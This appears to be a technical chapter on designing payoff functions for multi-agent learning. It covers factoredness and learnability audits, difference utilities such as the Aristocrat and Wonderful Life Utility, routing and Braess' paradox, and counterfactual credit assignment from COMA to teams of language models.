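Suppose the payoff and G changed in the same direction in 340 of 400 sampled switches. The estimate of F is then 0.85, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 0.018 and a 95% interval of about 0.815 to 0.885. This interval assumes the samples are independent. An operator might save runs by testing ten switches from each of 40 starting arrangements. If results from the same arrangement had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about 0.79 to 0.91.

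Errors in measuring welfare are more serious because they bias the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. Suppose the operator's logs give the wrong sign for the change in G 10% of the time, independently of whether the payoff is right. If the true F is 0.95, the observed share of agreements will be

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

With an error rate of e, the operator can recover the true value from

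F = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e),

which here gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. The same correction would raise the 0.85 from the 400 switches to about 0.94. It also widens the interval by a quarter, to about 0.89 to 0.98. With an error rate of 40%, the interval would become five times as wide, and at 50% the readings would contain no information about alignment.

The operator can estimate e by measuring the same switches twice. Two independent readings of a switch disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so at an error rate of 10%, 18% of repeats would disagree.

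The correction fails if errors in the payoff and in G are related. Under the team payoff, each program receives the measured G, so any error affects both numbers equally and the observed share is 1. The correction would raise this to 1.125, which is impossible for a probability. Small changes in G are also easier to misread than large ones, so a single error rate may be wrong for the switches on which the payoff and welfare conflict. In a simulator, the operator can avoid much of the problem by using the same machine failures and job arrivals in both runs.

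Measurement noise can make a payoff with low learnability look more learnable than it is. Suppose a program's payoff changes with a standard deviation of 1 when its own move changes and 10 when the others' moves do, so its learnability is 0.1. If each recorded change also has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 5, and the changes and errors are normally distributed, the estimate rises to √26 / √125 ≈ 0.46. The operator can correct for this by rerunning the same joint move, measuring the variance of the change in payoff between runs, and subtracting it from both variances in the ratio.

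### Maps of a rover team's rewards

Agogino and Tumer applied the two measures to a simulated team of 30 rovers exploring a plane with scattered points of interest. The team's reward for each point was the point's value divided by the squared distance to the nearest rover, so a second rover at the same point added nothing. Each rover had eight sensors, four for points of interest and four for other rovers, and a small neural network turned their readings into movements. The simulation added 10% noise to every movement.

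They compared the team reward with a selfish reward, which credited a rover for every point as if it were alone, and with a difference reward, which subtracted what the team would have earned without that rover. They also tested a version of the difference reward for rovers that could observe only part of the plane. They recorded the situations rovers met while moving at random and calculated both measures for each, without training rovers on any of the rewards. They then plotted the results with nearness to points of interest on one axis and nearness to other rovers on the other.

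The maps gave more information than a single average would have. In the setting with fixed points, the selfish reward was anti-factored over much of one region. The team reward's learnability was generally low, but it was adequate near points of interest, where a rover's own movements strongly affect the total. The difference reward for limited observation was much better aligned than the selfish reward and more learnable than the full difference reward, probably because fewer other rovers affected it.

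Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, report that in a harder setting with a changing environment, selecting a good reward with the maps was about 100 times faster than running the full simulation. They also used the maps to design rewards that suited what the rovers could observe and combined the best properties of the traditional rewards. The speed-up applies to the designer's choice of reward, not to the rovers' learning. It comes from a simulation in which the designers could recalculate the team's reward at will, and the method depends on finding two axes that separate the important situations.

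### Learnability as a training target

In 2022, Kim and colleagues used learnability differently, as a quantity to maximise during training. Each agent's payoff in their system is the team's expected future reward minus an estimate of the part due to the other agents. To estimate that part, the system describes each situation by a set of features and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of each feature to credit to the agent. It adjusts the weights to increase estimated learnability. They report better performance and faster training than existing methods, particularly on tasks with many agents, such as combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft.

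Their estimate is rougher than an audit because it replaces the effect of alternative moves with the change in features from one time step to the next. It also depends on the weights it is supposed to improve. If every weight were 1, the formula would give infinite learnability, even though nothing would be subtracted and each agent would receive the team payoff. A high estimate is therefore poor evidence that agents have a clear signal, and the case for the method depends on its training results.

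### Problems a good score can hide

The degree of factoredness, F, counts changes without regard to their size. Suppose that of 100 switches that raise a program's payoff, 95 each add one job to the cluster's nightly total and five each reduce it by 40. F is 0.95, yet the switches reduce the total by about one job on average. The operator already has the data to calculate the average change in G and should report it alongside F.

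The audit also changes only one agent's move at a time, so it would miss the 60 jobs that the two file-sharing programs could gain by switching formats together. Testing joint changes is not a simple remedy. Wolpert and colleagues consider a rule that any change that raises every agent's payoff must also raise welfare. In the bar game, dividing each night's enjoyment equally among those present satisfies this rule, because the payoffs add up to G. But in a typical run, equal division produced an average weekly total of 3.25, compared with 13.05 for the difference payoff.

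Finally, the results apply only to the kinds of arrangement the operator sampled. When 100 programs choose among five queues at random, each queue gets about 20 programs, with a standard deviation of 4. If the storage behind a queue fails when 50 programs use it, the audit will almost certainly never include a failure, though trained programs might well crowd onto that queue. Agogino and Tumer considered recording situations during learning instead of under random movement, and found little difference in preliminary rover tests. A system with sharp thresholds could behave differently, so the operator should repeat the audit after the programs have learned.

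Even for arrangements like those in the sample, 400 agreements out of 400 are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 0.75%. A learning algorithm that searches for high payoffs may find these rare disagreements much more often than random sampling does.

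## Choosing payoff functions the agents can learn

The operator needs candidate payoffs before an audit can rank them. The team payoff is aligned but hard to learn from. Tumer and Wolpert compare it to stock options, which usually work better in small companies than in large ones, where hardly anyone can see how their work affects the share price. A selfish payoff is easy to learn from but can be poorly aligned. A difference utility, like the difference payoff in the earlier examples, can be both aligned and easy to learn from, but the designer has to decide what to subtract from G.

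### What the designer can safely subtract

A difference utility for agent i has the form

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ),

where D is any function of the other agents' moves, z₋ᵢ. To show that it is factored, let agent i switch from move a to move b while the others stay where they are. The payoff changes by

[G(b, z₋ᵢ) − D(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(a, z₋ᵢ) − D(z₋ᵢ)] = G(b, z₋ᵢ) − G(a, z₋ᵢ).

D cancels, so the payoff and G change by the same amount. If the designer multiplies the payoff by a positive constant to suit the learning algorithm, the two changes still have the same sign. The proof assumes nothing about G or how the agents learn. A very poor estimate for D makes the payoff noisier but not misaligned.

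The one condition, that D must not depend on the agent's move, is easy to break when moves have later consequences. Suppose program 1 accepts a long job at nine that is worth 3 to the company, so program 2 has to turn away a job worth 5 at ten. Accepting lowers G by 2. To calculate program 1's payoff, the operator deletes its job from the night's log and subtracts the welfare of the edited log. But the edited log still shows program 2 turning its job away. Program 1 therefore gets 3 for accepting and 0 for declining, and it learns to accept.

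To avoid this, Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, delete from the log everything the move could have affected, which they call its effect set. Here that includes program 2's decision at ten. The payoff is now 3 for accepting and 5 for declining, which ranks them correctly. The edited log may describe a night that could never have happened, with jobs missing for no reason, but the proof requires only that the subtracted term be independent of the move. The operator therefore doesn't have to work out how the night would have gone without program 1, which would usually be much harder.

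The larger the effect set, the more the operator deletes and the less of the other agents' noise the subtraction removes. If a move affected everything, the subtracted term would be a constant, and the agent's payoff would be the team payoff minus that constant. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave weakly affected decisions out of the set, accepting a slight misalignment in return for a clearer signal.

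### The Aristocrat Utility

Learnability, Λ, is the gap between two moves' expected payoffs divided by the square root of the payoff's average variance. D cancels out of the gap, so the best D is the one that minimizes that variance.

Assume that the others' moves do not depend on what agent i does, and give each of agent i's possible moves a weight f(a), with the weights adding up to 1. For any given behaviour by the others, the average welfare over agent i's moves is

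Ḡ(z₋ᵢ) = Σₐ f(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ).

Now write G(a, z₋ᵢ) as Ḡ(z₋ᵢ) + H(a, z₋ᵢ), so that H is the amount by which move a beats the average. The weighted average of H over agent i's moves is always zero. The average variance of the payoff is then

Σₐ f(a) Var[Ḡ − D + H(a)] = Var[Ḡ − D] + Σₐ f(a) Var[H(a)].

The cross terms are missing because they add up to the covariance between Ḡ − D and the weighted average of H, which is zero. D appears only in Var[Ḡ − D], and this is smallest when D equals Ḡ, give or take a constant. The resulting payoff is

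AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − Σₐ f(a) G(a, z₋ᵢ).

Tumer and Wolpert call it the Aristocrat Utility, because it measures how far an agent's action stands above its average action.

In a small example, a program can use queue A or queue B. On busy nights, which are half of all nights, it adds 2 jobs to the cluster's total in A or 1 in B. On quiet nights it adds 10 in A or 9 in B. If the operator subtracts the welfare the cluster would have had without the program, the payoff is 2 or 10 in A and 1 or 9 in B, with a standard deviation of 4 in each queue. The program would need 128 nights in each queue before the one-job difference between them was twice its standard error. If the operator instead subtracts the average over the two queues, the variation between busy and quiet nights cancels. The payoff is then 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B every night, so one night in each queue is enough.

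The calculation requires the value of G for every move the agent could have made, which is manageable for five queues but not for a program with thousands of options. The weights in the subtracted average are also a problem, because Wolpert and Tumer use the agent's own probabilities of making each move, and these change once the agent starts to respond to the payoff. The payoff is then no longer the Aristocrat Utility for the agent's new behaviour.

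Suppose a program can add 12, 11 or 10 jobs, depending on which of three queues it uses. While it chooses at random, it adds 11 on average, and the queues' payoffs, measured against that average, are 1, 0 and −1. As the program learns to use the best queue nearly every night, the average rises to almost 12 and that queue's payoff falls to about 0, the same payoff the program recorded earlier for the second-best queue. The program now has a reason to try the second-best queue again, even though the queues haven't changed. Its payoff there will be about −1, so it will soon return to the best queue, but each such switch is noise for the other programs.

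The payoff is factored at each moment, but comparing payoffs that the operator calculated with different averages causes a problem. Holding the weights constant, for instance by making them all equal, removes the problem but adds some noise.

### The Wonderful Life Utility and its default

A cheaper payoff compares what happened with a single alternative:

WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ),

where cᵢ is a default move that the designer chooses in advance. This is the Wonderful Life Utility, named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. It needs only one extra evaluation of G per agent and is factored for any default, because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's actual move.

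The default does affect the noise. In the example of busy and quiet nights, a null move, which removes the agent from the system, left the program with 128 nights of work in each queue. Tumer and Wolpert recommend a default as close as possible to the agent's average move. With five equally likely queues, this would put a fifth of a program in each. No program can make that move, but it only has to go into the formula for G. If welfare at the average move equals the average welfare over the moves, as it does when G is linear in the agent's move, the result is exactly the Aristocrat Utility. Otherwise it is a mean-field approximation. An operator whose simulator accepts only whole programs would have to use a real move, preferably one similar to the program's usual choices.

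The Wonderful Life Utility with a null default is closely related to Groves payments. In the VCG example, team B's net gain was 12 − 10, total welfare minus the welfare the other teams could have had without it. This is the Wonderful Life Utility with absence as the default, if an agent's move is its report and G is the welfare after the operator has picked the best allocation. Every Groves mechanism gives each agent a difference utility, because it leaves the agent with total reported welfare minus any function of the others' reports. Economists usually choose that function to keep the payments reasonable, for example so that nobody loses by taking part. When the agents are programs, their payoffs are just numbers, so the designer can choose the function purely to reduce noise.

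Wolpert and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation of 100 agents on a ring, each of which chose three of four music formats. Agents were happier with formats that they liked, that their neighbours used and that many others bought, since popular formats were cheaper. G was total happiness. One version used a default of no formats, which they describe as essentially the Groves mechanism, and another used a default of all four. Both included a simulated annealing step. The second version did better, and their summary gives the improvement as more than two orders of magnitude, apparently in speed. This fits the advice about defaults, because an agent that always uses three formats is closer to using four than to using none.

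They take the result as evidence of a "short-coming of economics-like algorithms", which seems unfair to Groves. He designed his payments to solve a different problem, in which agents know their values and may lie about them. He did not design them to help an agent find its best move by trial and error.

### A hundred agents and a noisy measure of welfare

So far the subtraction has added no error, because the operator could calculate G exactly. It is less attractive if each evaluation of G contains an error, since a difference utility needs two evaluations and so includes two errors.

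Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 agents each choose 0 or 1, and G is the sum of their choices. One agent wants to learn whether 1 is better than 0, and its own choice changes G by 1. The other 99 choose at random, each adding a variance of 0.25, for a total of 24.75. By the same rule as before, if a payoff has variance σ², the agent needs 8σ² trials of each move before the effect of its choice is twice the standard error of that effect.

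With exact evaluations, the team payoff needs 8 × 24.75 = 198 trials of each move. (The earlier figure of nearly 800 nights assumed that each machine's output had a variance of 1 instead of 0.25.) For the difference utility, the other agents' choices cancel, so the payoff has no variance and one trial is enough. If each evaluation of G carries an independent error with variance v, the variance is 24.75 + v for the team payoff and 2v for the difference utility.

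| Variance of each evaluation's error | Trials per move, team payoff | Trials per move, difference utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 1 |
| 1 | 206 | 16 |
| 24.75 | 396 | 396 |
| 100 | 998 | 1,600 |

Subtraction is worse than using the team payoff once v exceeds 24.75, the variance due to the other agents. With 1,000 agents the threshold would be about 250, so large systems can tolerate much noisier evaluations.

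The threshold disappears if both evaluations share the same error, because the error cancels along with the other agents' choices. An operator can arrange this in a simulator, as in an audit. It is harder when G(z) comes from a real night and the subtracted term from a simulation, since the simulator will not reproduce that night's chance events. Partly shared errors also help. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference utility is 2v(1 − ρ). At v = 100, the difference utility beats the team payoff when ρ is above about 0.38, and when ρ is at least 0.5 it does so however large the errors are.

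The operator doesn't have to choose between subtracting everything and subtracting nothing. Any fraction b of the default term is still independent of the agent's move, so the payoff G(z) − b·G(cᵢ, z₋ᵢ) is still a difference utility. With independent errors, its variance is

(1 − b)² × 24.75 + (1 + b²) v,

which is smallest when b = 24.75 / (24.75 + v). At v = 100 the best fraction is about 0.2, and the agent needs 959 trials of each move, slightly fewer than under the team payoff and far fewer than under full subtraction. At v = 1 the best fraction is 0.96, which is hardly different from subtracting the whole term.

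Counting only trials also favours the difference utility, because it leaves out evaluations of G. The team payoff needs one evaluation per night for the whole system, while the difference utility needs 101, one for the actual night and one for each agent's default. With exact evaluations, the team payoff needs 198 trials of each of two moves, which take 396 nights and 396 evaluations. The difference utility takes two nights and 202 evaluations. At v = 1, the team payoff takes 412 nights and 412 evaluations, while the difference utility takes 32 nights but 3,232 evaluations. The saving in nights is well worth the extra evaluations if each is a quick calculation, but it may not be if each is a day-long simulation.

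### The bar game with 168 players

The researchers who invented these payoffs also ran the experiments on them. All the experiments are simulations in which a formula gives G exactly, so they belong in the top row of the table. The researchers used simple learning algorithms because they wanted to compare payoffs, not learners. Tumer and Wolpert also report good results on other problems, including scheduling jobs across a grid of different computers, which is close to the cluster's problem.

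In the bar game, Wolpert and colleagues simulated 168 players who each chose one of seven nights every week. A night with x players produced a total enjoyment of x·e^(−x/6), which is highest with six players, so putting six on every night would use only 42 of the 168. Each player kept an estimate of the payoff for each night, moved it towards the payoff it had just received, and chose its next night at random, with a growing bias towards nights with high estimates. The results are averages over 50 runs.

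The arrangement that maximizes G puts six players on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. Those 132 do poorly, but G measures only the total, so aligning payoffs with G does not make the outcome fairer. Players reached this arrangement in runs that used the Wonderful Life Utility with staying at home as the default.

The selfish payoff gives each player an equal share of the enjoyment on its night, which is e^(−x/6) when x players attend. A player in the crowd of 132 gets almost nothing and would get 0.31 by switching to a night with six players. The players therefore spread out until each night has about 24, which is close to the worst outcome for the group. Under the Wonderful Life Utility, the same switch gives a payoff of −0.03, because the seventh player reduces the other six players' enjoyment by slightly more than it gains. Staying in the crowd gives almost exactly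 0. The difference is small, but the payoff contains so little noise that players could learn from it.

Agents given the team payoff eventually reached that level, but they took 6,500 weeks. After 2,000 weeks, a typical run had a weekly total of 6.01, less than half the total with the Wonderful Life Utility. When only one night of the week counted towards G, agents given the team payoff took 1,250 weeks.

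In a later version of the game, Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and attending a fraction of every night to represent the average move. All three give a factored payoff. With the average default, players quickly reached the best possible total, even though it was based on the crude assumption that they chose all nights equally often. Staying at home did quite well, but over a narrower range of settings for how randomly the players chose.

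Attending every night was a poor default when players could go out only once or twice a week. It did not perform as well as the average default until players went out six nights a week, when the two defaults were nearly the same. A designer could not have chosen among the three defaults by checking alignment alone.

The average default requires more information, however. With staying at home as the default, calculating a player's payoff requires only the attendance on the night the player chose, because removing the player leaves the other six nights unchanged. The average default and the team payoff both require the attendance on all seven nights. In a large system with little central communication, this might be a good reason to use the stay-at-home default, even though its payoff is somewhat noisier.

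### Routing and Braess' paradox

Routers in a data network usually send packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. With this selfish payoff, adding a link to a network can make it perform worse, a result known as Braess' paradox. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the paradox with six travellers and two routes between a pair of towns. Each route has a narrow road, which costs each traveller 10 times the number of people on it, and a wide road, which costs 50 plus the number of people on it. With three travellers on each route, each traveller's cost is 30 + 53 = 83.

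Now someone builds a shortcut that lets a traveller use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Using the shortcut costs 10 plus the number of people on it. The first traveller to try it pays 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. But the second narrow road now carries four people, so the three who were already on it each pay 10 more, while the two left on the traveller's old wide road each save 1. The others are worse off by 28 in total. Travellers keep switching until two are on each of the three paths and everyone pays 92.

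Under a difference utility, the 28 would also count against the traveller who saved 2, so that traveller would stay on the original route. A toll of 28 would have the same effect on drivers who have their own utilities. Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal.

In the first routing experiments, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank's *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* compared shortest-path routing with the Wonderful Life Utility on two small networks, with 50 runs at each of three traffic levels. When routers knew all the recent loads, shortest-path routing produced delays 12.5% above the optimum on average, and the Wonderful Life Utility produced optimal delays. Routers that had to learn from local observations closed about 36% of the gap between those two delays.

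For each decision, these learning routers chose at random between their own best guess and the path that the fully informed shortest-path algorithm would have picked. The learners therefore had some help, so the comparison is not quite the one Wolpert and colleagues present, between a learner with local knowledge and a rival with complete knowledge.

The larger experiments used four kinds of network with between five and 18 routers, with and without extra links, and averaged 20 runs for each case. Some of the average costs per packet were as follows:

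| Network and traffic at each source | Shortest path, without link | Shortest path, with link | Learners, without link | Learners, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (4) | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly (2, 2, 2) | 123.3 | 133.3 | 124.0 | 122.5 |
| Bootes (4, 2) | 41.07 | 50.47 | 41.07 | 44.13 |
| Ray (6, 6) | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

Across the 26 combinations of network, cost function and traffic, the extra links raised costs in 18 cases under shortest-path routing and in five under the learners, three of which are in the table. The largest increase was about 31% for shortest-path routing and 7% for the learners. Wolpert and Tumer say that shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than the learners' costs, but one pair of their figures, 8.35 against 5.93, shows a larger gap. Their claim that the learners "almost always" avoid the paradox is slightly overstated,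 but the learners did avoid it much more often than shortest-path routing.

The learners did this with a payoff that was only roughly aligned. To simplify the calculation, Wolpert and Tumer ignored how a routing decision affects later congestion and treated all traffic bound for the same destination as part of the decision's effect set. They call the resulting estimate "rather poor".

The learners again had help. Each one only looked up the most similar past situation and never experimented, so Wolpert and Tumer let a fully informed version of the algorithm make some of the decisions, including half of those in the results above. Without it, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Hex network and worse on the Ray network, where more of the routers had a choice to make. A small amount of help was enough to put them ahead on Ray, and they needed very little on the other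 two networks. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Wonderful Life Utility gives routers the right goal, but weaker evidence that routers can learn to pursue it unaided, since the simplest learner failed on Ray.

### Combining imperfect devices

Tumer and Wolpert tested the Aristocrat Utility on a problem with many more agents. A factory has m measuring devices, and device j has a fixed error aⱼ. The task is to pick a subset whose errors cancel, which means making

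|Σ nⱼaⱼ| / Σ nⱼ

as small as possible, where nⱼ is 1 if device j is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Each device has its own agent, which decides whether to include it. A single agent's decision can be good or bad depending on the sum of all the other included errors, so this is a difficult setting for learning.

They drew 20 sets of devices and ran each method 50 times on each set, so every reported point is an average of 1,000 runs. Each run lasted 200 steps. All agents chose at random for the first 20 steps, then switched to their learning algorithms a few at a time, because switching all at once would have abruptly changed the conditions each agent had been learning about.

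With 100 devices, the Aristocrat Utility gave the smallest errors, followed by a greedy search that generated new subsets and kept the best one so far. Agents with the team payoff had difficulty learning. As the number of devices rose from 100 to 1,000, the gap between the Aristocrat Utility and the search widened to as much as twentyfold. Even random selection improves with more devices, because errors have more ways to cancel, but only the Aristocrat Utility improved faster than random selection.

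The twentyfold figure depends on a weak baseline, a greedy search limited to 200 steps. Tumer and Wolpert left out simulated annealing because it couldn't work in so few steps, and they didn't include any method written for this problem. The result shows that learners with a good payoff can make fast progress from few trials, but not that they would beat a specialised algorithm, or a general one with more time.

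The gap between the Aristocrat Utility and the Wonderful Life Utility is harder to explain. Let Δ be the amount by which including a device changes G. With equal weights, the Aristocrat Utility is Δ/2 if the agent includes the device and −Δ/2 if it doesn't. The Wonderful Life Utility, with "leave out" as the default, is Δ and 0 in the same two cases. The expected difference between the two moves is the same under both utilities, but the variances add up to half as much under the Aristocrat Utility, so an agent should need half as many trials. The same is true if the default is "include".

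A factor of two in trials seems too small to explain why one payoff made good use of the extra devices while the other improved no faster than random choice. Scale may be part of the explanation, since the agents chose with a fixed amount of randomness. If so, some of the Aristocrat Utility's advantage came from how well its scale suited the learning algorithm, and a designer might have gained part of that advantage by rescaling the other payoff, which is easier to compute.

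## Estimating payoffs when welfare cannot be recomputed

The bar game and the measuring devices came with formulas for G, so computing the welfare under another move took one more evaluation. The operator of a real cluster has only a log of what happened. To compute a program's difference utility, the operator has to estimate the welfare under another move in one of three ways. If the operator can reset the system, they can rerun the night with one move changed. They can also fit a model to past nights and use it to predict G for joint moves that nobody made. When moves have consequences over many steps, the operator can instead learn a value function, which predicts the total reward still to come.

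Learned models and value functions always contain some error. Whether that error varies with the agent's own move matters more than how large it is.

### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Most of the methods below use policy gradients. The agent picks its move at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters, and the learning algorithm makes moves with high payoffs more likely. Suppose a program has two queues and one parameter, θ, and chooses queue A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After each night the algorithm changes θ by a small step size times

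- (1 − p) × payoff, if the program chose A
- −p × payoff, if it chose B.

The average update is p(1 − p) × (payoff in A − payoff in B). If the operator subtracts the same number b, called a baseline, from both payoffs, the average update does not change.

Suppose the cluster finishes 950 jobs if the program chooses A and 948 if it chooses B, and p is 0.5. The correct baseline is the average, 949.

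| Baseline after A | Baseline after B | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +475 | −474 | +0.5 |
| 949 | 949 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 899 | 899 | +25.5 | −24.5 | +0.5 |
| 952 | 949 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.25 |

If the baseline is 50 jobs too low after both A and B, single updates are much noisier, but on average the program still learns to use A. It learns to use B if the baseline is just 3 jobs too high after A and correct after B.

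*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) gives a general condition under which a baseline leaves the expected gradient the same as under the team payoff. Given what the agent saw before it moved, the baseline's expected value must not depend on the move. The baseline can therefore be random, badly estimated or based on the other agents' simultaneous moves. Since the expected gradient stays the same, such a baseline can only help by reducing noise.

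### COMA's learned critic

An early method of this kind for neural networks was COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, tested it on battles in the video game StarCraft, where they could not replay a moment with one unit's move changed. It works as follows:

1. A network called the critic learns Q(s, u), the expected total reward from now on if the game is in state s and the agents make joint move u. The critic sees the whole battle, but each agent sees only its own surroundings. The agents no longer need the critic once training ends.
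2. For agent a, the critic holds the other agents' moves fixed and estimates a value for each move that a could make. The other agents' moves are inputs to the network, so a single pass gives all these values.
3. The baseline is the average of these values, weighted by the agent's current probability of making each move.
4. The agent's payoff is the value of the actual joint move minus the baseline:

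Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′)).

The sum runs over the agent's possible moves u′, π(u′) is the probability of each, and u₋ₐ is the other agents' moves. This has the same form as the Aristocrat Utility, where the average shifted as the agent learned, so old and new payoffs were not comparable. But a policy gradient method uses each payoff for an update and does not keep it to compare with later ones. The baseline's average effect on that update is zero.

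That argument applies only to the baseline. COMA also takes the first term, Q(s, u), from the critic, and an error in that term can depend on the agent's move. If the critic's estimate for queue A were 947 instead of 950 in the example above, the average update would be −0.25, as in the last row of the table. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum, but their proof requires the critic to have a suitable form and to learn faster than the agents.

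They trained each method 35 times on four kinds of battle. These are the average percentages of battles won at the end of training:

| Units on each side | Hand-written rule | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

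The ordinary baseline is the value of the state, whatever moves the agents make. The last two columns therefore isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. In three of the four battles, switching from separate critics to a central one added more. The hand-written rule still beat the average COMA team in the mixed battle.

### Learning the reward instead

A critic is hard to train because its targets include its own later estimates, which keep changing. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini et al., 2020) instead trains a network to predict the team's reward for a single step, which is an ordinary regression problem. An agent's payoff at each step is the team's reward minus the network's average prediction over the moves the agent could have made. The team's reward is observed, so the network's errors at that step affect only the subtracted average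 and do not bias the agent's policy update.

Castellini and colleagues compared this method with COMA and others on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten training runs per method. In one task, rovers had to spread out over landmarks. With three rovers, training with the learned reward model worked as well as training with the true reward function. With more rovers it worked less well, but still better than COMA. In the other task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight, and results with the learned model stayed close to those with the true function for all team sizes. With five and eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward. The comparison may put COMA at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they chose every method's learning rates on teams of three and kept them for larger teams.

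The rovers may have had trouble because the reward model's errors grew with the number of rovers, as their checks on randomly sampled situations and moves showed. Computing a baseline also requires predictions for moves the agents seldom make, and the model has the least training data on those moves. In a separate test, they added noise to the rewards used to compute the baseline. Normally distributed noise mostly cancelled out, but blanking out some of the rewards did more damage, particularly in the rover task. An operator should therefore worry more about missing log entries than about small random errors in the recorded ones.

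Their proof that the subtraction is harmless also has a gap. The payoff for a move includes all later steps, each with its own baseline. These later baselines depend on situations that the move helped to create, but the proof treats them as fixed. In the earlier example, one program accepts a job worth 3 at nine, so another has to refuse a job worth 5 at ten. Nothing the first program does at ten can change that hour's reward, so reward and baseline cancel, whether the reward is 0 or 5. Only the 3 for accepting remains, so the program learns to accept. COMA avoids this problem because it subtracts a single term, fixed at the time of the move, from an estimate of all future reward. The grid tasks would probably not reveal the gap, since a step towards a landmark or the prey is usually rewarded at once.

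### Successor features

COMA's critic and the reward model both have to predict the results of joint moves, and the number of joint moves grows exponentially with the number of agents. Kim and colleagues avoid this with the system described earlier, which credits each agent with a share of every feature of a situation. They fit weights w so that the weighted sum of the features, φ, approximates the reward. Another network learns the successor features ψ, which are the totals of each feature that the agent can expect from now on, with later steps counting for less. The same weights then give the expected future reward:

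V = Σₖ ψₖ wₖ.

If βₖ is the agent's share of feature k, the term that its payoff subtracts from the team's value is

V₋ᵢ = Σₖ (1 − βₖ) ψₖ wₖ.

A central critic estimates the team's value.

Kim and colleagues compared the method with six others, including COMA, on five StarCraft II maps, with five training runs each. It matched the others on the two easy maps, though it learned slowly at first on one of them. On the two maps with the most units to control (10 and 27), it was the only method that learned to win. In a simple chase with three predators, it learned more slowly than several other methods, probably because it also had to learn the features.

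This payoff may not be fully aligned because the subtracted term can depend on the agent's move. The features come from the agent's own observations, which change when it moves. In a game of capture the flag, Kim and colleagues found that learnability rose during training while factoredness fell slightly. They consider the fall small compared with the gain in learnability and attribute it to their approximation of the difference utility.

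### Re-running teams of language models

Language models increasingly work in teams, where one model might plan a solution and another carry it out. Each move is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. But a team that communicates only in text is easier to reset than a StarCraft battle. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reset the team to just before a message, replace that message with an alternative from the same model, and let the later agents finish the task. They repeat this several times for each alternative. A message's payoff is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

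The method is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects later agents, or if the operator can redraw any random parts. It may be biased if, for example, an agent consulted a website that has since changed.

Chen and colleagues checked their payoff estimates for a two-agent team against a reference of 16 fresh continuations for each message. Estimates from four continuations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room for improvement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it still did worse than the four-continuation estimates when trained on four times as much data.

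They then trained two-agent teams five times per method on mathematics problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 82.8% with re-runs, 74.5% with one score shared by every message in a run, and 69.3% with a learned critic. On the easier GSM8K, re-runs and shared scores tied at 93.4%. These tests limited each generation to 512 tokens (pieces of words). With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, re-runs improved the starting model's average over four benchmarks by 2.3 points, and the critic improved it by 1.2. Some of the large gain on MATH500 may therefore have come from learning to finish within a short limit.

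In a team this small, re-running also took fewer messages than separate full runs. Two plans with four solutions each give eight results from ten messages, while eight separate runs take 16. Longer chains lose this advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists as a limitation that the method's computation grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. In a chain of ten agents, trying four alternatives with four continuations each at every point would take 760 messages per problem, compared with ten for a single run.

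The payoffs may also be uninformative. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into halves and used each half to rank the opening messages. For the two-agent team, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64. For the ten-agent chain, the correlation was 0.01, mainly because the opening message hardly affected the result.

A comparison that takes less computing removes an agent. In Li, Tian and colleagues' *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one model thinks and another solves, and the thinker's payoff depends on how much better the team does than the solver alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models under one training algorithm. Under a second algorithm, it raised one model's accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered another's by 2.6. Each result comes from a single run, and with 500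 questions each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the evidence for a gain is weak. The method also has to generate and check extra solver-only answers, and Li and colleagues did not give the shared-reward teams the same amount of computing.

Chen and colleagues object that removing a message also changes what later agents read, so the comparison includes the effect of having any message at all. This effect shifts the payoff of every message an agent could have written at that point by the same amount. As argued earlier, the shift does not bias that agent's training, but it could mislead an operator who used the payoffs to decide which agent to drop.

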